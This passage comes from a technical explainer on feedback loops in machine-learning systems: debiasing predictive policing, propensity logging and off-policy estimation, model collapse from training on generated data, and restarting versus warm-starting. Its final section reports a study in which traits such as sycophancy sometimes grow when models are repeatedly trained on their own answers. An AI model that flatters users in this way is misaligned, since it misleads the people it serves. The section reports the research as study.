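Ensign and colleagues correct the urn by discarding records. When the officer finds a crime, the force draws a second ball, and it adds a ball for the crime only if the second ball belongs to the other area. If 90% of the balls are A's, the force keeps 10% of the crimes it finds in A and 90% of those it finds in B. If x is A's share of the balls, the daily probability of adding a ball is x × 0.10 × (1 − x) for A and (1 − x) × 0.11 × x for B, so the ratio between them is always 10 to 11.

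This has the same effect on average as weighting, and no record counts more than once. But the force throws away a lot of data, keeping records of only about 18% of the crimes it discovers when the split is 90:10.

Ensign and colleagues tested the method on PredPol, the commercial crime-prediction program, by filtering the incidents before the program trained on them, without changing the program itself. Without the filter, its predictions varied wildly across the 300 runs. With it, they still fluctuated, but around the correct shares. When the data also included crimes reported by residents, they filtered only the crimes discovered by officers, because in their model residents' reports do not depend on where officers go.

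Like the original urn, the correction assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate. It adjusts for how often they visit an area but not for the share of crimes they notice there. If they found only half of A's crimes, they would discover crimes at a rate of 5% in A and 11% in the other area, and the corrected record would give A 31% of patrols instead of 47.6%. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution might not work if this assumption is false.

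### What to record with each output

The system should record the propensity, the probability it gave to the chosen action, when it makes the choice, because the information needed to calculate it may soon change. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes a Microsoft service built on this principle and used to choose news stories for the MSN homepage.

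| What to record | Why |
|---|---|
| All the options available | To see what else the system, or a new model, could have chosen |
| The chosen option and its probability | To calculate the weight |
| The features the model used | To work out what a new model would have chosen |
| The model version and random share | To check the probability later |
| The time and a unique key | To match the choice with its outcome |

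The log should contain the features' actual values, because if it contains only links to a database, another program may update the entries before training. Agarwal and colleagues simulated this by resetting the browsing history in 20% of the MSN training records. The resulting model's estimated performance in training differed from its test performance by a factor of 1.2. With correct data, the two were always within 5% of each other.

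The system should log the propensity, but the model should not use it as a feature. When Agarwal and colleagues added a feature that marked the chosen article, the gap between training and test performance grew to a factor of 8.7. The feature was informative in training, but a live model can't use it because it doesn't exist until the system has made its choice.

The time matters because some outcomes arrive later than others. If the system trains on clicks as they come in, articles that people click quickly look better than they are. Agarwal and colleagues therefore wait for the same fixed period after every choice, ten minutes at MSN, and count the choice as a failure if no click has arrived by then.

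For lists, the operator also has to decide what counts as the output. *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) describes banner adverts that the advertising company Criteo filled with up to six products, drawn one at a time. The probability of a banner is the product of the probabilities of the successive draws. If only the set of products matters and not their order, the probability of the set is the sum of the probabilities of every possible order, and six products have 720 orders. Using the probability of a single order instead adds unnecessary noise to the estimates. *Quotient DAGs for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Xie and He, 2026) gives a way to calculate the exact sum without listing every order.

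### The price in variance

Weighting removes bias, but a few records can dominate the result. If a system chooses at random among 100 options in 1% of its decisions, each option that the model doesn't favour has a propensity of 0.0001 and a weight of 10,000. In a log of 20,000 decisions, such an option will appear about twice. If its true success rate is 5%, the weighted estimate will usually be 0%, but a single success will raise it to 50%.

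The effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, measures how serious this is. For 10,000 decisions from this system, each weighted by 1/p, it is only about 101. Training on such data is also risky. *Counterfactual Learning of Stochastic Policies with Continuous Actions* (2020) gives a simple example in which a model overfits to a single unlikely record with a high reward.

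Lefortier and colleagues measured the loss of precision on Criteo's single-product banners. They estimated a click rate of 0.536% for the system that produced the log, with a 99% margin of about 0.001 percentage points. For a system that chose products uniformly at random, the estimate was 0.480% and the margin was 0.063 percentage points, almost 50 times as wide. Both estimates used the same 21 million records.

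An operator who knows what the next model is likely to choose can give those options higher propensities in advance. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) treats this as an optimisation problem, in which the operator wants the most accurate estimate without making the service much worse for users. Once the data are logged, the operator can reduce the estimate's variance in three common ways.

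#### Clipping

Clipping replaces every weight above a chosen maximum U with U. A lower maximum reduces the variance but increases the bias, as *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2015) explains.

When outcomes can't be negative, clipping can only lower an estimate. If the maximum weight is 100, an option with a propensity of 0.0001 and a success rate of 5% has an average estimate of 0.0001 × 100 × 5%, or 0.05%. Clipping therefore makes rarely chosen options look worse than they are, which is the mistake that causes lock-in. Before rejecting an option, an operator who clips should check how many of the option's records reach the maximum weight.

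A better solution is to avoid tiny propensities in the first place. Li and colleagues always kept the top-ranked spelling and included each of the others with a probability between 10% and 90%.

#### Doubly robust estimation

Doubly robust estimation starts with a model's prediction and uses weighted records only to correct its errors. For a new model that always makes one choice in each case, the estimate is the average of

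prediction for the new choice + (1/p) × (outcome − prediction)

The second term applies only when the logged choice matches the new one.

Suppose the app's model predicts that viewers will finish 20% of astronomy videos, but the true rate is 50%. In 100,000 decisions with a propensity of 0.005, the app plays astronomy 500 times and viewers finish 250. The predicted rate implies only 100 finishes, which is 150 too few. Dividing 150 by 0.005 and then by 100,000 gives a correction of 30 percentage points, which raises the estimate to 50%. The method is called doubly robust because it is correct on average if either the propensities or the predictions are right.

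The variance now depends on the size of the prediction errors instead of the size of the outcomes. If people watch for about ten minutes and predictions are typically off by two minutes, the variance falls by a factor of about 25. For a yes-or-no outcome with a 5% success rate, even a perfect estimate of that rate reduces the variance by only about 5%, because individual successes remain unpredictable.

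*Beyond IPS* (Malmir, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) compared these methods on a large advertising system at Meta. Six ranking models had each served live traffic, so their true click rates were known. The system had no usable propensities, so the researchers estimated the weights with a classifier that matched each advert display to the model likely to have produced it. Average errors were 12–14% with predictions alone, 4% with weights alone and about 2% with the doubly robust method.

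Even so, the best method picked the top model of the five new ones only 44% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The leading models were almost tied, and Malmir and colleagues conclude that an operator should compare such candidates in a live test.

#### Using only the random share

The operator can also use only the uniformly random choices. Each option then has the same propensity, so no weights are needed. But if 1% of choices are random, this discards 99% of the data. With 100 options and 10 million decisions, only about 1,000 random choices will match those of a new model. Weighting the full log wastes less data, especially if the new model usually picks the same option as the old one, because records where their choices match have weights close to 1.

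The random share must include draws that happened to land on the model's top-ranked option. If the system marks a choice as random only when it differs from that option, the best option will be missing from the random data whenever the model ranks it first.

A reasonable compromise is to train on the whole weighted log and test on the random share. Testing on the system's own choices can change which model appears better. In the Yahoo news experiment by Jadidinejad and colleagues, one recommender scored slightly higher than another on randomly shown articles, but slightly lower on data that the other had selected. The error margins overlapped in both comparisons, so this is weak evidence that the order changed.

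### Errors in the log

Weighted estimates can look precise when the propensities behind them are wrong. Li and colleagues describe checking the propensities as one of the most critical steps in their work, and their tests exposed faults in earlier versions of their data. Two of the simplest checks are these:

- Add up an option's recorded probabilities over all decisions. The total should be close to the number of times the system chose it.
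- Average the weights π/p for a new model. The result should be close to 1.

Passing these checks does not prove that the log is right, since errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

#### Probabilities reconstructed afterwards

If the system didn't record its propensities, an engineer may try to recover them by running the old model again, but the features or the list of options may have changed. Small errors matter most for rare choices. If the true propensity is 0.0001 and the engineer calculates 0.0002, the option's estimated success rate is half what it should be, while the same absolute error in a propensity of 0.5 would make almost no difference.

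Agarwal and colleagues store each decision's key, which also seeds the random-number generator, so that the decision can be reconstructed exactly. An engineer can repeat the draw with the stored model and features and check that it gives the same choice. If it doesn't, something is missing from the log or has changed.

Estimating propensities from the data is sometimes acceptable. *Efficient Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback* (2018) proves that, in large samples, suitable estimates can give results as precise as any method allows. The log must contain everything that influenced both the choice and the outcome, which is hard to guarantee when several teams' programs affect what users see.

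#### Filters that override the random choice

An output often passes through other programs before it reaches the user. Suppose the video app picks astronomy with probability 0.5%, but a later filter replaces half of those videos with cooking. In 100,000 decisions, the app plays 250 astronomy videos instead of 500, and viewers finish 125. If the log still records a propensity of 0.005, the estimated finish rate is 125/0.005/100,000, or 25%. That is below cooking's 30%, so the app rejects astronomy again despite the randomising and weighting. Both checks reveal the fault, because the recorded probabilities add up to 500 when the app played only 250 astronomy videos, and the average weight for a model that always plays astronomy is 0.5.

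At MSN, editors sometimes locked a story in place, overriding the service's choice. Agarwal and colleagues report that typical systems record the editors' choice instead of the service's, so the recorded choice does not match the recorded probability. When they simulated overrides in 10% of the training records, training and test performance differed by a factor of 3.

The best solution is to apply the filters first and randomise among the options that remain. If that is impossible, the system should record both the option it drew and the one the user saw. The operator can then leave out decisions in which an editor had already fixed the output, since these involved no random choice. But leaving out decisions based on which option the system drew would create a new bias. In advertising systems like Meta's, auctions, stored results and business rules all act after the ranking model. Malmir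 and colleagues note that the final output may therefore have no well-defined propensity.

#### Options with zero propensity

If a new model would choose zero-propensity options for 20% of users, its average weight will be about 0.8, and the plain weighted estimate will count all those users as failures. Dividing the estimate by the average weight is a common way to reduce noise, but here it hides the gap by assuming the missing 20% would respond like everyone else. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) warns that methods designed for random logs are severely biased when the system always made the same choice in the same situation.

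A low average weight can also mean that the log is too small. Criteo's system gave every option some chance of being chosen, but Lefortier and colleagues found an average of 0.93 when they evaluated uniformly random choices for banners with two products. Records with very large weights would have raised the average, but they were so rare that few or none appeared in the log. The operator can tell the two cases apart by checking the recorded lists to see whether the system gave the missing options any chance.

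Doubly robust estimation still produces a value for options with zero propensity, but that value relies entirely on the model's predictions, which may contain the original mistake. Malmir and colleagues show that more data of the same kind does not remove this error. They recommend a live test when a new model would often choose outputs that are rare or absent in the log.

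## Adding data the system did not influence

Weighting cannot recover outcomes that the log does not contain. Outside data can fill these gaps without exposing users to outputs the model predicts will fail.

In the video app that stopped playing astronomy, viewers had finished two of ten astronomy videos, and cooking scores 30%. Suppose the operator asks a panel of people who don't use the app to try astronomy videos, and they finish half of them. After n panel viewings, astronomy's score is

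(2 + 0.5n) / (10 + n)

The score is above 30% once n is more than 5, so six viewings with three finishes are enough to bring astronomy back into the app. The app's own records then correct the remaining error. But if the panel has different tastes from the app's users and finishes only 25% of the videos, no number of viewings will lift the score above 30%.

Adding a small amount of data the system did not influence, just once, works here because the app calculates a success rate for each topic. A system that learns from counts, such as the policing urn, needs such data continually, and even then part of the error remains.

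### Sources for predictive systems

| Source | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys | Asking a random sample of residents about crime | People forget, or decline to answer |
| Reports from the public | Emergency calls | Some areas report less than others |
| Records from before deployment | Loans made before the lender used a model | They age, and earlier decisions selected the cases |
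| Sites without the system | A hospital that has not installed it | Its patients may differ |

The Oakland simulation shows how a survey can help. Lum and Isaac used public-health surveys to estimate where drug users lived, and Ensign and colleagues could then judge the patrols against those estimates.

The same data show why records from before deployment may not be a fair sample. Police had recorded 87 times as many incidents in the busiest area as in the randomly chosen one, but the busiest area's estimated rate of drug crime was less than twice as high. This gap could have arisen without a prediction program, because officers choose where to look anyway.

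### Residents' reports in the urn

Return to the two-area urn, with crime rates of 10% in A and 11% in B and a correct patrol share of 47.6% for A. Suppose that residents of both areas report crimes every day, wherever the officer is. The force gives reports a weight of w and the officer's discoveries a weight of 1 − w. If A's share of the balls is x, the average daily additions are

A: (1 − w) × 0.10x + w × 0.10

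B: (1 − w) × 0.11(1 − x) + w × 0.11

As with random visits, the mix settles where new balls no longer change it. This gives the quadratic equation that Ensign and colleagues derive, which for these crime rates is

0.01(1 − w)x² − (0.01(1 − w) + 0.21w)x + 0.10w = 0

The table gives the solution for several weights. In the last column, A's residents report only half of the crimes in their area.

| Weight on reports | A's share if reports are accurate | A's share if A reports half |
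|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 9% | 5% |
| 10% | 38% | 22% |
| 50% | 46% | 30% |
| 100% | 47.6% | 31% |

Even a little outside data has a large effect, because reports keep adding A's crimes to the record when no officer goes there. But the officer's discoveries still depend on where the patrols go, and when reports have a weight of 10%, discoveries make up 82% of what the force adds, so the record settles between the two sources.

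The error grows with the difference between the areas. For Oakland's two busiest areas, with equal weights on reports and discoveries, the equation gives the busier one 60% of patrols instead of 56.7%. When paired with the randomly chosen area, the busiest area gets 66% instead of 61%. Ensign and colleagues point out that feedback does little harm if crime rates are similar, but then there is little reason to predict them. In their simulations, PredPol remained prone to runaway feedback even when its data included many reports.

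The force can remove the remaining error by also weighting its discoveries by propensity. The weighted discoveries then agree with accurate reports, so any mixture of the two is correct.

If the reports are biased, the force can't reach the right answer by adding more of them. In the last column, more weight on reports moves A's share towards 31%, which is what the reports alone imply. The reports still help, because A's share would be zero without them. Weighting the discoveries as well, with half the weight on each source, would bring A's share to about 41%.

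Patrols may also influence crime reports, if residents report more crimes when they often see an officer. Ensign and colleagues suspect that their results came as close as they did partly because they assumed no such influence. A police force that randomises some of its visits can check for this influence by comparing the number of reports after random visits with the number when the officer was elsewhere.

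### How generative models lose rare content

Shumailov and colleagues described model collapse in *The Curse of Recursion* (2023) and again in *Nature* a year later. In model collapse, models trained repeatedly on generated data lose rare content. *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad et al., 2024) is another early study of this kind of training.

Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, list three kinds of error that build up over successive versions of a model. Each version learns from a finite sample, its design may be unable to represent the data exactly, and training may not find the best model the design allows.

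Sampling error alone can eliminate rare content. Suppose a topic appears in one of every 1,000 documents, and each version of a model trains on 1,000 documents that the previous version wrote. The chance that none of them covers the topic is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or 37%. If that happens, the next version never writes about the topic, so no later version can learn it. The chance that the topic has disappeared is 73% after five rounds and 84% after ten.

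The topic's average share across many such chains of models stays at one in 1,000, because the topic becomes too common in the few chains where it survives. Each chain still loses variety. Xie and Hu report that, with no real data, a language model eventually produces only one outcome, and that the probability of ending on a given outcome equals that outcome's original share.

Outside data can bring the topic back. The fresh share is the part of each round's training data that is newly collected outside data. The table shows how often, in the long run, a version's training data contain nothing on the topic.

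| Fresh share | With 1,000 documents a round | With 10,000 documents a round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always | Always |
| 10% | 67% | 2% |
| 50% | 42% | 0.02% |
| 100% | 37% | 0.005% |

With 1,000 documents and a fresh share of 10%, the topic always returns eventually, but it is absent from two thirds of versions. With 10,000 documents, the same share is almost enough. A developer therefore has to consider both the fresh share and the number of fresh examples of rare content that arrive each round.

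### Replacing or accumulating data

These calculations assume that each round's data replace the previous round's. Gerstgrasser and colleagues challenged this assumption in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), arguing that a model avoids collapse if new data accumulate alongside the old. Hardt agrees that developers rarely discard data in practice.

To see why keeping data helps, suppose each version estimates one number, such as average sentence length, and the estimate from one round of data has variance v. If the latest output replaces all earlier data, each version starts from the previous estimate and adds a new error, so the variance after t rounds is tv, which grows without limit.

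If the developer keeps everything, the kth batch makes up only 1/k of the pool. Its sampling error moves the estimate by 1/k as much and adds v/k² to the variance. The total is

v(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …)

which never exceeds 1.64v. Rare content is also safer, because a document that stays in the pool can become a smaller part of it but can't disappear.

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob et al., 2024) is more pessimistic, and argues that even a small proportion of generated data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Suppose, for example, that 1% of the records come from a generator whose sentences are ten words too long. The estimated average sentence length is then 0.1 words too high, and a larger dataset with the same mixture will not reduce this error.

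The dispute is partly about what counts as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say a model avoids collapse if its error stays within a limit over many rounds. Dohmatob and colleagues say it does so only if the error keeps falling as the dataset grows. An error that levels off at 0.1 words counts as collapse only under the second definition, although few users would notice it.

### How quickly fresh data remove an inherited error

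Neither argument covers starting data that are already wrong, for example because they include an earlier model's mistakes. Hardt derives what happens in this case for a language model that predicts the next word.

Let P∗ be the distribution of next words in the outside data, P(t) the distribution that version t has learned, and λ the generated share of each round's data. The fresh share is then 1 − λ. If the model learns its training data exactly, the next version is

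P(t+1) = (1 − λ)P∗ + λP(t)

Subtracting P∗ from both sides gives

P(t+1) − P∗ = λ(P(t) − P∗)

Each round therefore multiplies the error by λ. With a fresh share of 10%, the error after t rounds is 0.9^t of its initial value, and it falls below a tenth after 22 rounds. This rate is the same however bad the first model was. Under this formula, collapse is irreversible only while no outside data arrive, whereas Xie and Hu describe it as generally irreversible.

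The share of fresh data can shrink over time and the error will still approach zero, provided that the shares add up to infinity. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the error falls to a tenth of its original size after nine rounds and continues towards zero. If they are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, their sum is finite, and the error never falls below half its original size.

#### If the developer keeps all the old data

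Keeping every old record slows this process enormously. When the model has learned the pool exactly, the data it generates have the same distribution as the pool, so adding them changes only the pool's size. Only the fresh data reduce the error. If a round adds r fresh records and brings the pool to N records, the error is multiplied by

1 − r/N

Suppose the pool starts with 100 records, and each round adds 10 fresh records and 90 generated ones. The error shrinks by 5% in the first round (10/200), by 3.3% in the second (10/300), and by less each time after that. After t rounds, the remaining error is roughly proportional to t^(−0.1). After 22 rounds, 76% of the starting error remains. Reducing it to a tenth takes about 15 billion rounds, or 41 million years at one round a day.

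This is consistent with the finding that accumulation prevents collapse. Hardt assumes unlimited data, so there is no sampling error and the only question is how long an inherited error lasts. The sentence-length calculation measures how quickly new sampling errors build up. The table shows both effects over 100 rounds, with 100 new records in each. It gives sampling error as a multiple of the variance from one round's data.

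| Training data | Inherited error remaining | Sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| Latest generated data only | 100% | 100 |
| All generated data, old and new | 100% | 1.6 |
| Latest data only, 10% fresh | 0.003% | 5.3 |
| All data, with 10% of each addition fresh | 66% | 0.8 |
| All outside data and only the latest generated data | Practically none | 0.1 |

Keeping old data controls sampling error but also preserves any mistakes in that data. Accumulation is the safer choice when the first pool consists of good human text, since there is little error to remove, but if the pool is already contaminated, keeping all of it preserves the contamination.

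The approach in the last row avoids both problems. The developer keeps every outside record but discards generated data after one use, so the outside share rises from 10% in the first round to 18% in the second and 25% in the third. The inherited error falls below a tenth of its initial size after seven rounds. This works if the outside data stay relevant and the developer can tell them apart from generated data.

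### How much fresh data is enough

In Hardt's theorem any constant fresh share is enough, however small. Experiments suggest that much larger shares are sometimes necessary.

*Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) provides the clearest comparison. Diffusion models generate data by gradually removing random noise. Khelifa and colleagues began with artificial data that form five clusters in ten dimensions, using 100,000 points a round and a statistical estimator in place of a neural network. They then trained a neural network on 50,000 small pictures of clothes from Fashion-MNIST, a public dataset.

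Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) used the same pictures in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, but with only 128 training examples a round, and added random noise to some of the generated data before reusing it. They counted a chain of models as a failure if, after six rounds, the share of typical bags had fallen below half its original value.

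In *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training*, Du, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters on mixtures of original training examples and unfiltered generated ones. They tested the models on mathematics, coding and question answering.

| Study | Model | Outside share | Rounds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khelifa and colleagues | Estimator, artificial data | 10% | 20 | Clusters steadily disperse |
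| | | 50% | 20 | Some spreading, structure survives |
| | | 90% | 20 | Stable |
| Khelifa and colleagues | Diffusion model, clothes | 10% | At least 10 | Rapid loss of sharpness and variety |
| | | 90% | At least 10 | Quality holds |
| Zhang and colleagues | Small image generator, bags | 56% | 6 | Risk of failure above 20% |
| | | 88% | 6 | Risk of failure below 20% |
| Du and colleagues | Pythia | 80% or more | 1–3 | Within 3% of the starting performance |
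| | | Below 70% | 1–3 | Performance 8–15% worse |

Du and colleagues provide the weakest evidence. Their paper lists no institution and describes Shumailov and colleagues' research as a study of image generation, although that research included language models. They report that the models' confidence became unreliable two to three rounds before accuracy fell, which is hard to establish in an experiment of at most three rounds. Their finding that larger models cope better conflicts with a claim in Xie and Hu's review that larger models amplify collapse. The 20% limit on generated data is at best a rough guide to short runs of fine-tuning.

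Khelifa and colleagues' image results are mostly visual, because measuring the distance between two collections of images is unreliable. They do show the expected pattern, however, and their theory helps explain it. Under certain conditions, a squared error from m rounds ago contributes in proportion to

(1 − α)^(2m)

where α is the fresh share. If every round added the same error, the total would build up to 5.3 times one round's error with a fresh share of 10%. With 50% it would be 1.3 times, and with 90% it would be 1.01 times. A small fresh share therefore puts a limit on the damage, but the limit may be too high for the model to be useful. Khelifa and colleagues also prove that if each round's error stays above some minimum, the model keeps departing from the real data by a significant amount.

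#### Why the answers differ

No new errors accumulate in Hardt's model, whereas each experimental model makes new errors in every round. The size of those errors depends on the amount of data. A group that makes up 5% of 128 pictures has about six examples, so chance can easily remove most of it. That is much less likely with 50,000 pictures, where the same percentage is 2,500 examples.

Developers also often sample from language models at a temperature below 1, which makes common words even more common. At temperature T, the sampler raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. With T = 0.8, a word with a probability of 10% appears only 6% of the time. If the next version trains on that text, the word becomes even rarer.

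*Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) includes this effect. Its equation for the point where the mix settles gives the long-run share of a word that should appear 10% of the time, when there is only one alternative and T is 0.8.

| Fresh share | Long-run share of the rarer word |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 6.8% |
| 90% | 9.6% |

Here fresh data don't return the model to the human distribution, even with unlimited records, because the sampler introduces the same bias every round and outside data can only offset it. Du and colleagues generated their examples at a temperature of 0.8 and cut off the least likely words, which may be one reason their models deteriorated so soon. A developer can reduce the need for fresh data by generating training text at a temperature of 1 without the cut-off, though more of the text may then be poor.

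Marchi and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Briesch and colleagues as evidence that small, fixed shares of real data can't stop collapse. Marchi and colleagues also prove that a high enough ratio of human to generated data guarantees the model will end up near the right distribution. For ten equally common outcomes, a temperature of 1 and no training error, this guarantee requires more than 200 human records for every generated one. The required ratio grows with the square of the number of outcomes, so for a vocabulary of 50,000 equally common words it would be about five billion to one.

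But in this special case, the equation behind the theorem leads back to the human distribution for any ratio above zero. The theorem's ratio is therefore sufficient but not necessary, and the theorem is no reason to abandon smaller shares.

Studies also define failure differently. After six rounds in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated pictures as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. Noise had moved other pictures into the bag category while making the real bags less typical, so a developer who counted only the pictures labelled as bags would have seen no problem. Xie and Hu suggest monitoring the variety of word sequences and performance on rare subjects, which tend to deteriorate early.

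Therefore, no single percentage is safe for every system. A developer can run a small-scale pilot of the loop for several rounds, with the intended sampling settings, and measure how much of the important rare content remains. The pilot should use as many examples of that content per round as the real system would, since using fewer would exaggerate the loss.

#### Checking generated data

Generated data are less dangerous if something other than the model checks them. A developer can run generated code against tests, for example, and keep only the programs that pass. The test results add information that the model did not supply. Marchi and colleagues warn that such checks can be expensive and are only as reliable as the checker. Checks also can't restore a kind of program that the model has stopped writing.

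### Proving that data are outside data

These remedies depend on knowing which records the system influenced. Suppose a developer believes 10% of the training data is fresh, but 30% of those supposedly fresh records are the model's own output. The true share is 7%, and cutting the inherited error to a tenth of its original size takes 32 rounds of retraining instead of 22.

The damage is permanent if human text disappears from the supply quickly enough. If the true share of fresh human text is 10% in the first round and halves each round after that, the shares add up to only 20%, and about 81% of the starting error remains however long training continues.

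#### Date cut-offs

The simplest safeguard is to use only pages that an archive saved before the system's release. The date shown on a page is not enough, because someone may have rewritten the page since then. Earlier systems, such as automatic translation, could still have influenced the archived pages.

Old data also keep the deployed model out of date. In Hardt's model, retraining converges on the distribution of the outside data, so if those data end in 2022, retraining pulls the deployed model back towards the language and facts of 2022. A cut-off date therefore suits stable content, such as older literature, better than news or prices.

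#### Provenance records

A developer who needs recent data can record each item's source when adding it to the collection. A useful record includes the author or program that produced the item, the date, and any model version involved. It should also note whether the author could see the system's output, because a doctor's diagnosis, for example, isn't outside data if the doctor read the system's prediction first.

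Data the system did not influence is easiest to identify on a platform that generates content itself, because the platform can label each item at creation. Labels are much less reliable once content leaves the platform, since someone who copies a paragraph into a web page usually doesn't copy its label. Text written entirely by a person may also repeat a claim the author learned from the system.

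#### Detecting generated text

Without a record, the developer has to judge from the content. Xie and Hu describe proposals to add watermarks, hidden patterns in generated material that let a developer find it and filter it out. This works only for models whose developers add a watermark, and rewriting may remove it. Marchi and colleagues note that people are not a dependable alternative because they often rely on misleading cues to recognise generated language.

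Suppose a detector removes 90% of generated text and wrongly removes 5% of human text. If half of the original collection was generated, 9.5% of the filtered collection is still generated. If newer models are harder to recognise and the detector catches only half of their text, the figure rises to 34%.

The detector also removes some human text by mistake. If these mistakes fall mainly on unusual writing, the filter deletes the rare content that the developer was trying to protect. A developer should therefore test the detector on known human text from each group or subject rather than rely on its average accuracy.

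#### Testing for influence

Adding random noise to predictions can also test whether outside data is free of the system's influence. A lender, for example, could randomly raise some people's predictions and lower others', then compare the two groups' survey answers. If the answers differ by more than chance would explain, the survey is part of the feedback loop.

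## Retraining from scratch or from the last version, and how often

A new version that starts from the previous version's weights, called a warm start, can inherit old mistakes even if the training data is clean. The alternative is to retrain from scratch, which means starting from random weights for a small model and usually from the same fixed base model each time for a large language model.

In the video app, the log contains ten astronomy plays, of which viewers finished two, so the live model scores astronomy at 20%, although the true finish rate is 50%. Suppose the operator adds 500 randomly chosen astronomy plays and viewers finish 250 of them. The combined finish rate is then 252/510, or 49%. Suppose also that one round of training moves a warm-started model halfway from its old score to the score the data support. The table shows the new astronomy score in each case.

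| Starting weights | Old log only | Old log plus random plays |
|---|---|---|
| Last version | 20% | 35% |
| Fresh | 20% | 49% |

Fresh weights don't help without the random plays. The random plays improve both models, but the one that starts from old weights needs several more rounds to catch up. An operator can train the same four versions of a real system and test them on outside data held back from training. If fresh weights do better than old ones on the same improved data, the old weights are contributing to the lock-in.

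Deleting the astronomy records has a less predictable effect. A warm-started model tends to keep its low score for astronomy, but a fresh model gives astronomy its default score for unfamiliar topics. If that default is above cooking's 30%, the app will play astronomy again and the new records will reveal the mistake. Otherwise, astronomy stays hidden. Randomising a share of outputs is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the default.

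Restarting from a base model also restores whatever that model had learned. If its developer trained it on web pages that included an earlier system's output, every restart brings back the influence of that output.

### Fifty generations of self-training

In *SIGMA*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026) compared restarting a language model with carrying over its weights as it trained on its own text for 50 generations. They used OPT-125m, a small open model with 125 million parameters, and 1,000 passages of software documentation, each 64 tokens (words or parts of words) long.

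In each generation, the current model wrote a continuation of every documentation passage, and the next version trained on these continuations and no real text. One run restarted each generation from the original OPT-125m, while the other continued from the previous generation's weights. The training settings were otherwise the same.

To measure variety, Gu and colleagues gave every version the same set of prompts. A separate model, which never changed, converted each answer into a list of 384 numbers, v, so that answers with similar meanings had similar lists. For a sample of n answers, they calculated

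G = sum of vvᵀ over the sampled answers

variety = log det(G + 0.001 × I) − 384 × log n

where I is the identity matrix and det is the determinant. The determinant is large if the answers spread in all 384 directions and close to zero if they repeat a few patterns. The drift is the change in this score since the original model.

After 50 generations, the drift was about −151 with restarts and −1,537 with carried-over weights. Averaged over the 384 directions, that is −0.39 with restarts and −4.0 with carried-over weights. Because the score is a logarithm, these changes mean that the typical variance of the answers fell by about a third with restarts and by 98% with carried-over weights.

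After six generations, drift was similar in the two runs, at −135 with restarts and −156 without. It stayed between −108 and −181 in the restarted models for the rest of the experiment. With carried-over weights, it passed −1,200 by generation 20 and reached −2,192 at generation 42. A pilot of five or six generations would have missed this difference.

Drift in the carried-over run was also erratic, recovering to −305 at generation 35 and then falling below −1,200 again in the next generation. Gu and colleagues report one run of each kind with one small model, so the tenfold difference at generation 50 is not a reliable estimate for other systems. There is stronger evidence that restarts reduce drift, because from generation 20 onwards the drift without restarts was at least six times as large as the drift with them in every generation but one.

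#### The measure that did not show the loss

Gu and colleagues also calculated a more cautious measure, which assumes that answers outside the sample could spread as widely as possible. On this measure, the final drift was −142 with restarts and −2.4 with carried-over weights. In generation 19, the carried-over run scored 1,921 above its starting value.

They explain that the allowance for unseen answers can hide a real loss, which is reasonable. They also suggest that the score rose because the answers had become concentrated on a few templates, but this does not fit their formula. If the number of answers and the allowance are fixed, concentrating the answers in fewer directions lowers the score. Such a large jump more likely means that the number of answers outside the sample changed. The cautious measure is therefore poor evidence that carrying weights over is safe.

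Both runs lost variety by simpler counts. The share of unique word pairs fell from 73% to 33% with restarts, and from 72% to 25% without. Gu and colleagues also measured how much a few short phrases dominated the text. Converted into a variety score like the earlier one for topics, their result fell from about 10,000 to 75 with restarts and to 10 without.

Restarts can't prevent this part of the loss, because each new model still learns from the previous model's text. The sampling settings probably contributed, since they excluded the least likely 5% of words at each step. Adding real text to the training mix would address the loss in the data, but this experiment didn't test how much is needed.

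### Whether traits grow

A model that trains on its own output might also exaggerate its habits. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving models a trait and then training them repeatedly on their own answers. (An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing.) The seven traits included sycophancy, hopelessness, superstitious optimism, a mystical tone and a low opinion of human nature.

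Roe and colleagues first trained each model on a small set of examples of one trait. In every later cycle, the current model generated the training data for the next. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, rated the answers to 12 questions per trait on a scale from 1 to 100. They counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points higher than the first trained model's.

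#### Learning by imitation

In supervised training, a model learns to imitate examples. When models were restarted each cycle and trained this way on chat answers, their traits mostly persisted or faded. With 250 or 1,000 new examples per cycle, the mystical tone stayed roughly constant, and in some longer runs it lasted at least 20 cycles without growing.

Amplification did occur, but small changes could stop it. Superstitious optimism grew when the first model was trained on 24 examples of it and each later model on 30 or 40 generated answers. With 26 initial examples, it almost disappeared by the sixth cycle. Roe and colleagues repeated several cases in which a trait had grown, using new random seeds. The trait grew again in 43 of 170 runs that reused the original first model, but in only one of 170 runs where they retrained that model too.

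Training on documents instead of chat answers gave a similar result, with 12 cases of amplification in 270 runs. The runs used models from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters and restarted every cycle. In the clearest examples, traits grew with 30 generated documents per cycle but stayed level or faded with 50.

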